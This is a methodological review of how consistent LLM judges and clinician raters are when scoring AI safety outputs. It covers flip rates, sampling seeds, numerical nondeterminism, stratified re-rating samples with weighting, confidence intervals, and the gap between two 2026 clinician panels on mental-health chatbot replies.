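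*The Coin Flip Judge?* used many more repeats on fewer items. Two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared pairs of answers to 29 tasks, repeating every comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1. The paper measures instability by the flip rate, the share of runs that depart from a judge's most common verdict on a task. The average was 13.6%, but the medians were only 4% and 6%, because most of the instability came from a minority of tasks. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 of the 29 tasks. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on 8 tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10.

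The paper takes the average flip rate to mean that roughly one in seven evaluations would change on a re-run. This understates how often verdicts change, because either run can depart from the usual verdict. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 20%, two runs disagree 32% of the time.

In other respects the design makes judges look less stable than they might be in ordinary use. The paper deliberately uses pairs of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so a judge that favours whichever answer comes first would change its verdict even without any randomness of its own. At a temperature of zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-4.1-mini still reached 50% on one task. The paper attributes the remaining flips to technical variation in OpenAI's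 service. However, a judge that always chose the first answer would also produce a flip rate of about 50%, and the design can't separate this order effect from technical variation.

The same judges also scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 10. The ICC for a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, even though their flip rates were almost equal. Stable comparisons don't guarantee stable scores, or the reverse, so a team should measure consistency in the format its study uses.

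### Close calls, clear cases and averages

Judges can look much more consistent when they rate safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 judges compare 2,303 pairs of answers and decide which was safer or whether they tied. The prompts covered misinformation, child sexual abuse material, toxicity, sexually explicit content and self-harm. When the researchers repeated the comparisons at a temperature of zero, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0% for Mixtral 8x7B (which the paper calls Mistral 8x7b) to 5.7% for GPT-4 Turbo.

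The overall win rates moved by at most 0.6 percentage points, probably because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute the individual changes to near-ties, since slight numerical noise can reverse a verdict only if the judge's logits for the two options are almost equal. On this view, a changed verdict may just mean that the two answers are about equally safe, and forcing the judge to give the same verdict each time would hide that.

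Experiments with easier and harder decisions support this explanation. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, asked three small open-weight judges to choose the best of five answers and repeated each judgment 100 times. They measured reliability with McDonald's omega, a coefficient from psychological testing. At a temperature of 1, omega was 0.70 to 0.72 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult questions on which usually no more than one of the five answers was correct. It was 0.63 to 0.64 on SQuAD, a reading test on which usually all five were correct, and 0.46 to 0.61 on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench.

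In a separate test, the judges only had to mark an answer correct or incorrect, with the right answer in the prompt, and omega was about 0.99. Its absolute values are hard to interpret because researchers designed it for combined numerical scores, and the judges in the first experiment chose letters from A to E. The contrast between the tasks is more useful. A judge is more likely to repeat itself when the prompt contains the right answer than when the judge has to choose among several good answers.

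This suggests that a safety rubric criterion such as "gives the number of a crisis line" will produce more consistent verdicts than "has the right tone". A detailed rubric may be one reason why the judges that Bentley and colleagues tested repeated themselves so closely. The model also matters, since Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 differed widely on the same yes-or-no questions in SummaC.

Lowering a judge's temperature is not a dependable remedy for inconsistent ratings. In Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's experiment, lowering it from 1 to 0.25 raised omega on BIG-Bench Hard from 0.72 to 0.80 for one judge but reduced it slightly for the other two. At a temperature of zero, omega was 1 for every judge on every task because the output was identical each time. They call this "fixed randomness". The judge repeats one draw from a range of possible verdicts, and the researcher can no longer see the range.

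Some apparently stable results are for averages, not single answers. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when a user's harmful intent emerges over a conversation about an image. GPT-5-mini scored safety awareness on unsafe conversations and helpfulness on harmless ones, both from 1 to 5. When it re-scored the same outputs from five models three times, the standard deviations were between 0.003 and 0.066 points, and the paper describes the judge as highly consistent.

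Those standard deviations are for each model's average score, which changes little even if the individual scores change. Suppose each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average over 752 conversations, the number of base scenarios in the benchmark, would vary with a standard deviation of only 0.5/√752, or 0.018, well within the range that Liu and colleagues report. Their check supports comparisons between models whose averages differ by several tenths of a point. It can't show whether GPT-5-mini would give a particular conversation a 2 again, which a team would need to know before using the scores to pick out dangerous answers.

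### A judge that repeats its mistakes

A judge that always gives the same answer the same score is not necessarily trustworthy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested whether consistent scores can be trusted, using two small judges that run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each judge scored the quality of 300 answers three times, from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers. LLaMA gave identical scores in all three runs for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%.

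But the correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. On average, LLaMA's scores were 23.0 points higher than the human average and Qwen's were 9.5 points higher. LLaMA was therefore less accurate than Qwen by this standard, although it was more repeatable. Its correlation with people was much higher on factual questions (0.592) than on mathematics (0.026).

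With only two judges, the study can't establish that more repeatable judges tend to be worse, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that they aren't always better. Its numbers may not apply to safety ratings. GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a very small and dated model, wrote all the answers, and the scores measured quality. Tiwari doesn't give the judges' temperature, so a low setting may account for much of the repetition. The human raters also agreed unusually well, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, which few safety studies could expect.

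Repeating a comparison does not expose a bias that a judge applies consistently, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed for safety ratings. They gave each judge an answer and a copy that began with an apology and a refusal but then continued with the same content, so the correct verdict was a tie. In one example, the copy apologised and said it could not respond, then supplied the requested tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory. Mixtral 8x7B changed no verdicts when comparisons were repeated, but favoured the apologetic copies by a net 40 percentage points. Claude 3 Sonnet changed 0.1% of its verdicts and favoured the copies by 46 points.

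If a judge's scores for the same answer vary widely, a single score can't be a precise measure of anything about that answer. Good repeatability rules out only this problem.

### Averaging and voting over repeated runs

Averaging k runs of one judge reduces only the part of its error that varies between runs. The lasting part recurs in every run:

error variance = Var(lasting) + Var(run-to-run)/k

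In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the run-to-run variance of single scores was about 0.36. If the errors that persist across runs had a variance of 0.50, the total would be 0.86 for one run, 0.59 for the average of four and 0.52 for the average of sixteen. More runs could not bring it below 0.50. Averaging would have made little difference for Tiwari's LLaMA judge, whose scores for one answer had an average standard deviation of 0.28 points, compared with an average overestimate of 23 points.

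The usual method for labels is a majority vote. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared it with a single run and with turning sampling off, checking each against human labels on SummaC. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the consistent summaries a judge labels correctly and the inconsistent summaries it labels correctly.

| Judge | One run, average (standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
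|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% (2.1) | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% (0.5) | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% (0.3) | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but this is less convincing because the losses were 0.2 to 0.7 points, and none was larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

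Taking a majority vote across runs helps only on answers that the judge usually labels correctly. If each run has a 0.9 probability of being right, the majority of three runs is right 97% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time with three runs and 75% with eleven, and it takes about 65 runs to reach 95%. If the judge is wrong in 60% of runs, adding runs makes the majority wrong more often.

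*The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates how many runs are needed for a stable majority vote. A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. On average, a majority vote needed about 3 runs to reach 90% agreement with that verdict and 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 tasks with average flip rates of at least 10%, it needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 were too few for 95%. Because the comparison was with the same judge's own majority, these figures measure how quickly its verdict settles, not whether it is right. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, although some of those votes were probably close enough to change by chance.

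It makes sense to start with a few runs on every answer and add more where they disagree. In safety work, though, taking the majority rating can discard a useful warning. If a judge rates an answer dangerous in two runs out of five, the answer counts as safe, just as if no run had raised a concern. A team that records how the runs split can send such answers to a clinician.

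## Drawing the re-rated subset and the role of fixed seeds

An automated judge can score every answer twice, but clinicians seldom have the time, so most studies with human raters re-rate only a subset. The team has to decide how many answers to re-rate and which ones, and give readers a way to check that nobody picked the convenient ones.

### The case for a fixed selection seed

The argument for fixing the selection seed before scoring begins has four premises:

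1. A subset can speak for the whole set only if chance decides which answers are in it.
2. People who have seen the scores can steer a subset towards easy answers, whether or not they mean to.
3. Readers can't tell a random subset from a chosen one by looking at it.
4. If the team commits to a seed beforehand, readers can repeat the draw and check that it gives the same subset.

In a simple random draw, every answer is equally likely to be selected. Averaged over all possible draws, the match rate in the subset equals the match rate in the whole set, and the team can calculate how far a single draw is likely to differ from it. If someone picks the answers by hand, this calculation is not valid, and the result describes only the answers that were picked.

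The bias from picking answers by hand can be large. Suppose two ratings match 98% of the time on 800 clear answers and 70% of the time on 200 borderline ones, for an overall rate of 92.4%. A researcher who picks 100 answers, only 5 of them borderline, will report about 96.6%. The researcher may have done this innocently, by leaving out long conversations to spare the clinicians. Selection can also make raters look worse, as in the Estonian subjectivity study, whose team chose some texts because their first scores were far apart.

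A random draw could produce any 100 answers, so the subset alone doesn't show how the team chose it. If the team uses a fixed seed, anyone with the same list and code can repeat the draw and get the same answers. The team should publish the ordered list of answer IDs, the code and the software version along with the seed, because re-sorting the list or using a different program can change which answers are picked.

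A fixed seed lets readers check that the re-rated subset was drawn at random, but only if the team didn't try several seeds first. It doesn't improve the estimate, since rolling dice would give an equally good one with an equally wide interval. Suppose the true match rate is 90%, and a team re-rates everything with a cheap judge, draws 20 subsets of 50 answers and reports the best one. On average it will report about 97%, and a reader who checks the published seed will still reproduce the draw. Re-rating 20 subsets with clinicians would cost too much, but a team could still look at which answers each seed picks and discard the seeds that pick hard ones.

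The commitment therefore needs a date that outsiders can verify, for example from a timestamped preregistration. Alternatively, the team can agree to use a number it doesn't control, such as the result of a national lottery on a named future date. Rein and colleagues' seed, 20260714, looks like a date (14 July 2026). A date leaves less room for choice than an arbitrary number, but a team could still try several dates.

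If the team publishes the seed before the first round of scoring, raters who can work out which answers the team will check may take more care over those. To prevent this, the team can first publish a hash computed from the seed and a long random string, then reveal the seed and string after that round. Nobody can work out the seed from the hash, but anyone can later confirm that the seed and string produce the hash. Without the random string, a reader could find a short seed by trying every number.

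### Sampling seeds should differ between runs

With sampling seeds, which start a model's random choice of words, the logic reverses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, distinguish two ways to describe a model's output Y. Without a fixed seed, it is a random draw:

Y ~ D(P)

Here P stands for the model's probabilities for the next tokens, and D is the procedure that picks tokens from them. A seed fixes the state R of the random number generator. If the model, prompt, settings and numerical environment also stay the same, the output is fully determined:

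Y = D(P, R)

Repeating a judge call with the same seed tests whether the software reproduces its output, and so whether other people could replay the study. But a successful replay gives a reliability of 1 by construction, the "fixed randomness" that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty described. To estimate run-to-run variation, the team has to use a different seed for each run. Recording the seeds doesn't affect the estimate, but it lets others replay a particular run.

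Giving every answer in a run the same seed can also keep the judge's random errors from averaging out across answers. Suppose a judge writes a one-word label and has a 60% chance of writing "unsafe" for each of 100 borderline answers. With separate seeds, about 60 will be labeled "unsafe". In a simple implementation, a shared seed supplies the same random number between 0 and 1 to every call, so all 100 answers are labeled "unsafe" if the number is below 0.6 and "safe" otherwise. The team can avoid this by computing each call's seed from the run number and the answer's ID.

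Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested whether talking to a reflective chatbot beforehand improves a group's discussion of a political issue. Their judge, Google's Gemma-4-31b-it, evaluated all 10,486 messages from 391 groups in three runs, each with a different sampling seed. It first classified each message as relevant or irrelevant, then scored the relevant ones on seven dimensions, such as the quality of justification and respect for counterarguments.

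All three runs agreed on relevance for 98.9% of messages. Among the 8,001 messages that were labeled relevant in every run, the ICC for the total score was 0.878, although the totals matched exactly only 55.8% of the time. The ICC was between 0.73 and 0.91 for the individual dimensions and 0.953 for group averages, which the study's main conclusion is based on.

The judge scored everything three times, so these figures contain no error from drawing a subset. They describe a single run, but the study used the consensus of all three, which should be more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.96 for the mean of three total scores. This estimate covers only the errors that change between runs, as does any estimate based on repeating one judge.

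### Why identical settings can give different output

A fixed seed or a temperature of zero should, in theory, make a judge's output identical every time. It often doesn't, because computers round to a limited precision after each addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the first addition loses the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up very many terms for each token, and tiny differences in the totals can change which token the model selects.

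Researchers disagree about why the order changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to how a graphics processor schedules parallel threads. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He rejects this explanation for ordinary text generation. He points out that a graphics processor returns exactly the same result each time it repeats a matrix multiplication on the same data, even though its threads run in parallel.

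He attributes the variation to batch size instead. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums. The same judge call may therefore involve a different order of additions at a busy time than at a quiet one. The user can neither see nor control the other requests, so the variation looks random.

To test this, Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different outputs, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team replaced the standard routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. This is strong evidence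 for the batch explanation, at least on that system.

The fix slows generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 outputs took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the same work, for SGLang, a widely used program for running open models.

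Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of such differences by running four open models without random sampling under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. The competition has only 30 questions, so a few changed answers shift the score substantially. On MATH500, a larger test, the same model's standard deviation with BF16 was 1.04 points.

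The reasoning models generally varied more than the others because a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning. A judge that writes a long analysis before its score plausibly has the same problem. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably between supposedly identical runs, while those near 0 or 1 shifted much less. This fits Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's view that such noise changes verdicts only on near-ties.

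Numerical noise is a poor substitute for different seeds for measuring run-to-run variation. At a temperature of zero, it can show that a verdict was close, but how often it does depends on other users' traffic on the server. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs and error bars where the budget allows, or 32-bit precision for a single run without sampling.

### Which services accept a seed

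Teams that run an open model themselves can set the seed and control the hardware, but commercial services offer less control. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its two main text interfaces, still listed a seed, but as a best-effort beta feature that doesn't guarantee identical output. Each response can also include a "system fingerprint" that identifies the configuration that produced it. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes seeded outputs as "(mostly) deterministic" and warns that they may change when the fingerprint does.

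OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface for new projects. A user in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, said that this interface has no seed setting and believed that the older interface's seed was deprecated. The reference from May 2026 doesn't mark the older interface's seed as deprecated. On Microsoft's Azure service, the seed is a preview feature, and Microsoft warns that outputs are generally less repeatable when the limit on their length is larger, even with the seed set.

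Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* lists a seed parameter for Gemini models, again on a best-effort basis, and describes output at a temperature of zero as "mostly deterministic". The service uses a random seed by default, so a team that wants to repeat its runs has to set one.

Some newer Claude models don't let users adjust sampling. According to the 7 October entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

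A study can still use such a model as a judge by repeating the calls and storing every output with its time, model name and any fingerprint. The study can estimate run-to-run variation from the repeated calls, although nobody can replay a particular run. If the fingerprint changes between the two ratings, some of the disagreement may come from a change in the judge.

### How many answers to re-rate

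Suppose a rater scores 50 randomly drawn answers again and 48 of the labels match. The match rate is 96%, but another 50 answers would probably have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The simplest textbook formula gives 91% to 101% here, which is impossible at the upper end. Wilson's formula behaves better when the match rate is close to 100%:

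interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed match rate, n is the number of re-rated answers and z is 1.96. For 48 matches out of 50, the interval is about 87% to 99%, so the true mismatch rate could be from 1 in 100 to more than 1 in 8.

| Answers re-rated | Matching labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 87% to 99% |
| 100 | 96 | 90% to 98% |
| 200 | 192 | 92% to 98% |
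| 500 | 480 | 94% to 97% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many re-rated answers. The number re-rated matters far more than the share of the whole set, unless that share is large. Re-rating 10% means 20 answers in a study of 200 and 1,000 in a study of 10,000. A team should first decide which match rates it needs to rule out. If a match rate below 90% would undermine the study and the team expects 96%, 50 re-ratings are too few, and 100 would be only just enough if the result came out as expected.

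The formula also requires the answers to be independent. If the subset contains several answers to the same prompt, a rater who misreads that prompt may be inconsistent on all of them. For groups of m answers whose outcomes correlate at ρ, the effective sample size is n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With 100 answers in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, this is 100/2.8, or about 36. Drawing one answer from each of 100 prompts avoids the problem.

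The bootstrap is the usual way to get a confidence interval for kappa or the ICC. The team draws a sample of the same size from the re-rated answers, with replacement, recalculates the coefficient, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap is unreliable when a label is very rare. If only 2 of 100 re-rated answers are unsafe, about 13% of the bootstrap samples contain neither of them.

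### Stratified draws for rare unsafe answers

A simple random sample contains few unsafe answers when they are rare. If 20 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, a 10% subset contains two on average, but none about 12% of the time and one or none about 39% of the time. A subset of about 140 answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one unsafe answer, but a single one gives almost no information about how reliably the rater recognises unsafe answers.

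A stratified draw solves this by dividing the answers into groups, or strata, and sampling each at its own rate. Suppose the first rating marked 20 answers unsafe and 980 safe. The team re-rates all 20 unsafe answers and a random 80 of the safe ones:

| First label | Answers | Re-rated | Same label again | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 20 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Safe | 980 | 80 | 76 | 12.25 |

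The subset now contains a far larger share of unsafe answers than the full set, so its raw match rate of 90/100 is not a good estimate of the full set's match rate. Weighting each re-rated answer by the size of its stratum divided by the number drawn from it corrects this. Each safe answer has a weight of 980/80, or 12.25, and each unsafe answer has a weight of 1. The weighted match rate is (14 × 1 + 76 × 12.25) / 1,000, or 94.5%.

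Kappa changes much more, from 0.68 with the raw counts to 0.32 with the weights, because the four answers that changed from safe to unsafe stand for 49 answers in the full set. A team that forgot to reweight would report more than twice the correct value. As usual with a rare label, a single answer can noticeably change the weighted figure, and one more changed answer would lower it to 0.27.

The standard error of the weighted match rate is √[Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ], where Wₕ is a stratum's share of the full set, pₕ is its match rate and nₕ is the number re-rated. This gives an interval of about 90% to 99%, roughly what a simple random sample of 100 would give. The team has lost little overall precision and has re-rated all 20 unsafe answers, whereas a simple random sample would have included about two of them. It still needs the safe stratum, because re-rating only the 20 flagged answers would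 reveal nothing about dangerous answers that the first rating missed.

When the strata depend on the first scores, the team can't draw the re-rated subset until the first round is complete. It can still commit to the seed, the strata definitions and the sample sizes beforehand.

Papers don't always distinguish the two kinds of draw. Li and colleagues compared their judge with people on 108 messages, which they call a random sample in the main text. In the appendix, they describe stratifying the sample by topic, experimental condition and the judge's first scores, and they mention no reweighting. The omission may not matter much here, because the strata for relevant messages were the low, medium and high thirds of the scores, and an even draw from thirds stays close to the original mix.

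### Twenty posts about suicide

Stratification is most useful when ratings are expensive and the rare cases matter most. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) faced both conditions in *Beyond the Flag*, when they built a benchmark from 516 posts on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum. People, not chatbots, wrote the posts, but the sampling problem is the same. One psychiatrist rated every post on a four-level scale: Indicator (no clear personal risk), Ideation (passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress), Behavior (active thoughts with signs such as considering a method) and Attempt.

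To check the labels, three psychiatrists independently relabelled 20 randomly chosen posts without seeing the original labels. The original annotator appears to have been one of them. If so, comparing his old and new labels would also give a small intra-rater check. Quadratic-weighted kappa for the three pairs of psychiatrists was between 0.938 and 0.957. Each pair disagreed on only two or three posts, and never by more than one level.

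These results are excellent, but 20 posts are too few for firm conclusions. Agreement on 18 of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 97%. The high kappas also depend on the absence of large disagreements, since quadratic weighting penalises small ones lightly. If one psychiatrist had called a single post Indicator and another had called it Attempt, a kappa of 0.94 would have fallen to roughly 0.75. No disagreement in the 20 posts exceeded one level, but the true rate of such disagreements could still be as high as about 14%, or some 70 posts in the full set.

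Ideation is the rarest level, with only 54 of the 516 posts, so a random sample of 20 would contain about two, and about one sample in ten would contain none. Krishnan and colleagues warn that the interval around each kappa is wide and that the check has little power to detect disagreement on the rarer levels, particularly at the boundary between Ideation and Behavior, where the automated methods they tested struggled most. They claim only that other clinicians can apply the rubric, and note that the remaining 496 labels come from one rater.

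Their caution is appropriate, but a different draw could have supported a stronger claim. Drawing 15 posts from each level would have given 60, with weights from 3.6 for Ideation to 14.1 for Attempt. This would have tripled the psychiatrists' work, and agreement on 12 of the 15 Ideation posts would still have had an interval of 55% to 93%. When clinicians' time is this scarce, a team may do better to re-rate mostly posts at the boundary that matters for its conclusion and reweight the results.

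### A re-rating protocol

Missing re-ratings can spoil even a well-drawn subset. Suppose a clinician re-rates 45 of 50 answers and 44 of the new ratings match the originals. The match rate is 98% for the returned answers, but it would be 88% for all 50 if the missing five were the difficult ones and none would have matched. Replacing the missing answers with easier ones would hide this problem, so the team should report how many are missing and give both figures.

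A stratified subset may also contain a much higher proportion of dangerous answers than the rater saw the first time, which could shift a person's standards. Mixing in new answers that are probably safe brings the proportion back down. A model judge that gets a fresh prompt for each answer doesn't need these extra answers.

The protocol below works for people and judges. It covers every rubric dimension because the reliability of one doesn't carry over to another.

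```
BEFORE SCORING
  sort all answers by a fixed ID
  choose one selection seed
  choose the strata and the number to draw from each
  publish with a timestamp:
      the ordered list of IDs, the code and the software version
      the strata and sample sizes
      hash(selection seed + long random string)

FIRST RATING
  for each answer:
      score every dimension
      if the rater is a judge:
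          record model version, settings and sampling seed

DRAW
  reveal the selection seed and the random string
  for each stratum:
      draw the planned number of answers at random
      weight = answers in stratum / answers drawn

SECOND RATING
  put the drawn answers in a new random order
  hide the first scores and the strata from the rater
  if the rater is a person:
      wait for the planned interval
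      mix in new answers
  if the rater is a judge:
      start each answer with a fresh prompt
      use a new sampling seed and record it
  score every dimension with the same rubric

REPORT
  for each dimension:
      unweighted table of first against second scores
      weighted match rate and coefficient
      95% interval for each
      weighted average change between the two ratings
  number of drawn answers without a second rating
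```

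## Agreement among human raters of safety

When people rate AI outputs for a study, their disagreements add error to its results. Researchers also check automated judges against human ratings, and they can't show that a judge is accurate if those ratings depend on who gave them.

Two studies from 2026 measured agreement among clinicians who rated chatbots' replies to people in distress. One found very poor agreement, while the other found enough to use the clinicians' ratings as a reference for judges.

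### Two panels of clinicians

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to score 360 single answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The models were answering invented messages about ten kinds of risk, including suicidal thoughts, delusions and substance use. The single-rater absolute-agreement ICC was 0.269 over all eight factors in the rubric. It was highest for active listening (0.295) and lowest for boundaries and disclaimers (0.087), which covers whether an answer makes clear what a chatbot can't do and when the user needs a professional.

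In Bentley and colleagues' study, the clinicians' alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82), and all three raters gave the same rating for 74.7% of the 450 conversation-dimension pairs.

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists, who each rated every answer | Two psychologists and four counsellors or therapists, with three raters per conversation |
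| Material | 360 single answers | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Scale | 1 to 5 on eight factors | Four categories on five dimensions, using a 30-item form |
| Preparation | One 90-minute calibration session | Training and calibration, then feedback between batches of 30 conversations |
| Overall alpha | 0.147 | 0.77 |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed most on the topics with the highest stakes. They measured disagreement with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the three scores from their mean. It was 0.602 for answers about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for ADHD. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 have a deviation of 0.67, and scores of 4, 4 and 5 have one of 0.44, so the typical difference between topics was modest. However, the six answers with the most disagreement were all about suicide or self-harm, although such answers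 made up a fifth of the set.

### Possible reasons for the gap

The gap between the two studies is even wider when both use alpha, so the choice of coefficient doesn't explain it. The topic doesn't explain it either, because Bentley and colleagues tested how chatbots handle suicide risk, one of the topics that most divided the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study.

Combining several dimensions into one coefficient may have raised the figures in both studies. If clinicians rated every conversation "Best Practice" for detecting risk and "Suboptimal" for respecting the limits of AI, alpha for the two dimensions together would be 1, even though the clinicians hadn't distinguished any conversation from another. Jafari and colleagues' overall ICC is higher than the ICC for six of the eight factors, possibly for this reason. In Bentley and colleagues' study, agreement also varied by dimension,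 and clinicians disagreed 34% of the time about whether the chatbot had guided the user to human care.

The material being rated probably matters more. Bentley and colleagues' simulated users ranged from no suicide risk to immediate danger, and the clinicians used all four categories, with 24% of ratings at "High Potential for Harm". Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists mostly saw fairly safe answers, and their average scores for severity of harm were between 3.9 and 4.7, where 5 means no foreseeable harm. Rating errors of the same size produce a lower reliability coefficient when the answers are this similar in safety.

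*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports an extreme case of this effect. Three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether steps of legal reasoning were present in a text, but kappa was only 0.14, which the paper attributes to one label dominating. Serious faults can also be too rare to measure agreement about them. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had diabetes clinicians rate 288 answers three times each, and only 6 of the 864 ratings included a major safety concern.

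However, similar answers can't fully explain Jafari and colleagues' results. On boundaries and disclaimers, the three psychiatrists' average scores were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13 on a five-point scale.

The rubrics also differ in the kinds of question they contain. On Bentley and colleagues' form, raters answer questions about specific behaviours within each dimension, such as whether the chatbot gave a valid 24-hour crisis service, and fixed rules convert their answers into a rating. Jafari and colleagues' rubric combines several behaviours into one score. For boundaries, a 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. An answer that recommends a doctor, avoids diagnosis and has no disclaimer fits neither description.

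Psychiatrist C, the strictest of the three on this factor, gave high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. VERA-MH's rubric classifies failing to disclose or remind the user of the chatbot's AI status as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", so clinicians should record the same rating whether they consider the reminder essential or pointless. The alpha of 0.77 therefore shows that clinicians can apply this standard consistently, but not that they would have chosen it.

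Training and shared habits may also have raised agreement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH and also employed the researchers. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared employer may have inflated agreement and that the results might not hold without intensive training and feedback. Jafari and colleagues kept their calibration short because they worried that longer discussion would make raters conform to the group instead of judging independently.

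The two studies can't show how much each of these differences contributed. To find out, a team could have both kinds of panel rate the same answers with both rubrics. It should also have each clinician rate some answers twice. Neither study had clinicians repeat ratings, so some of the disagreement between them may come from individual clinicians rating inconsistently.

### Carelessness, ambiguity and principled differences

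*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement about safety. Raters may misunderstand the task or do it carelessly, the rubric may be ambiguous, or raters may hold different views about what is safe. Raters' mistakes call for better training and quality control, an ambiguous rubric calls for clearer wording, and different views about safety call for a discussion of how to take them into account.

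A team can check for each cause of disagreement separately. Careless raters often contradict themselves when they rate the same answers again. If the rubric was ambiguous, disagreement should shrink once the wording is clearer. Disagreement that persists after both checks is more likely to be about principle. But the checks can miss a rater who misunderstands the task consistently. For example, some people label the user's request instead of the chatbot's reply, and would probably repeat the mistake.

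Oesterling and colleagues also warn that ambiguity and differences of principle overlap, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. Their example is a rule that answers should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Whoever clarifies the wording has to decide whose understanding of these values counts.

Jafari and colleagues argue that their psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different principles. They interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards and found that A looked first for direct harm, B asked whether the answer would encourage someone to seek help, and C put most weight on cultural context. On this view, no correct score exists, so more discussion can't produce one.

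The interviews make this plausible, but some of the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But differences in severity alone can produce a negative alpha. If three raters gave every answer a 2, a 4 and a 5 respectively, alpha would be about −0.5. The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended weakly to rise and fall together. Jafari and colleagues also note that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, so this adds little evidence.

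They also describe C as seeing the most danger in the answers, because C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm. But under their rubric, high scores on these factors mean little or no harm, so C considered the answers the least harmful while being the strictest about empathy and boundaries. These views could still be coherent, but they differ from the paper's description of C.

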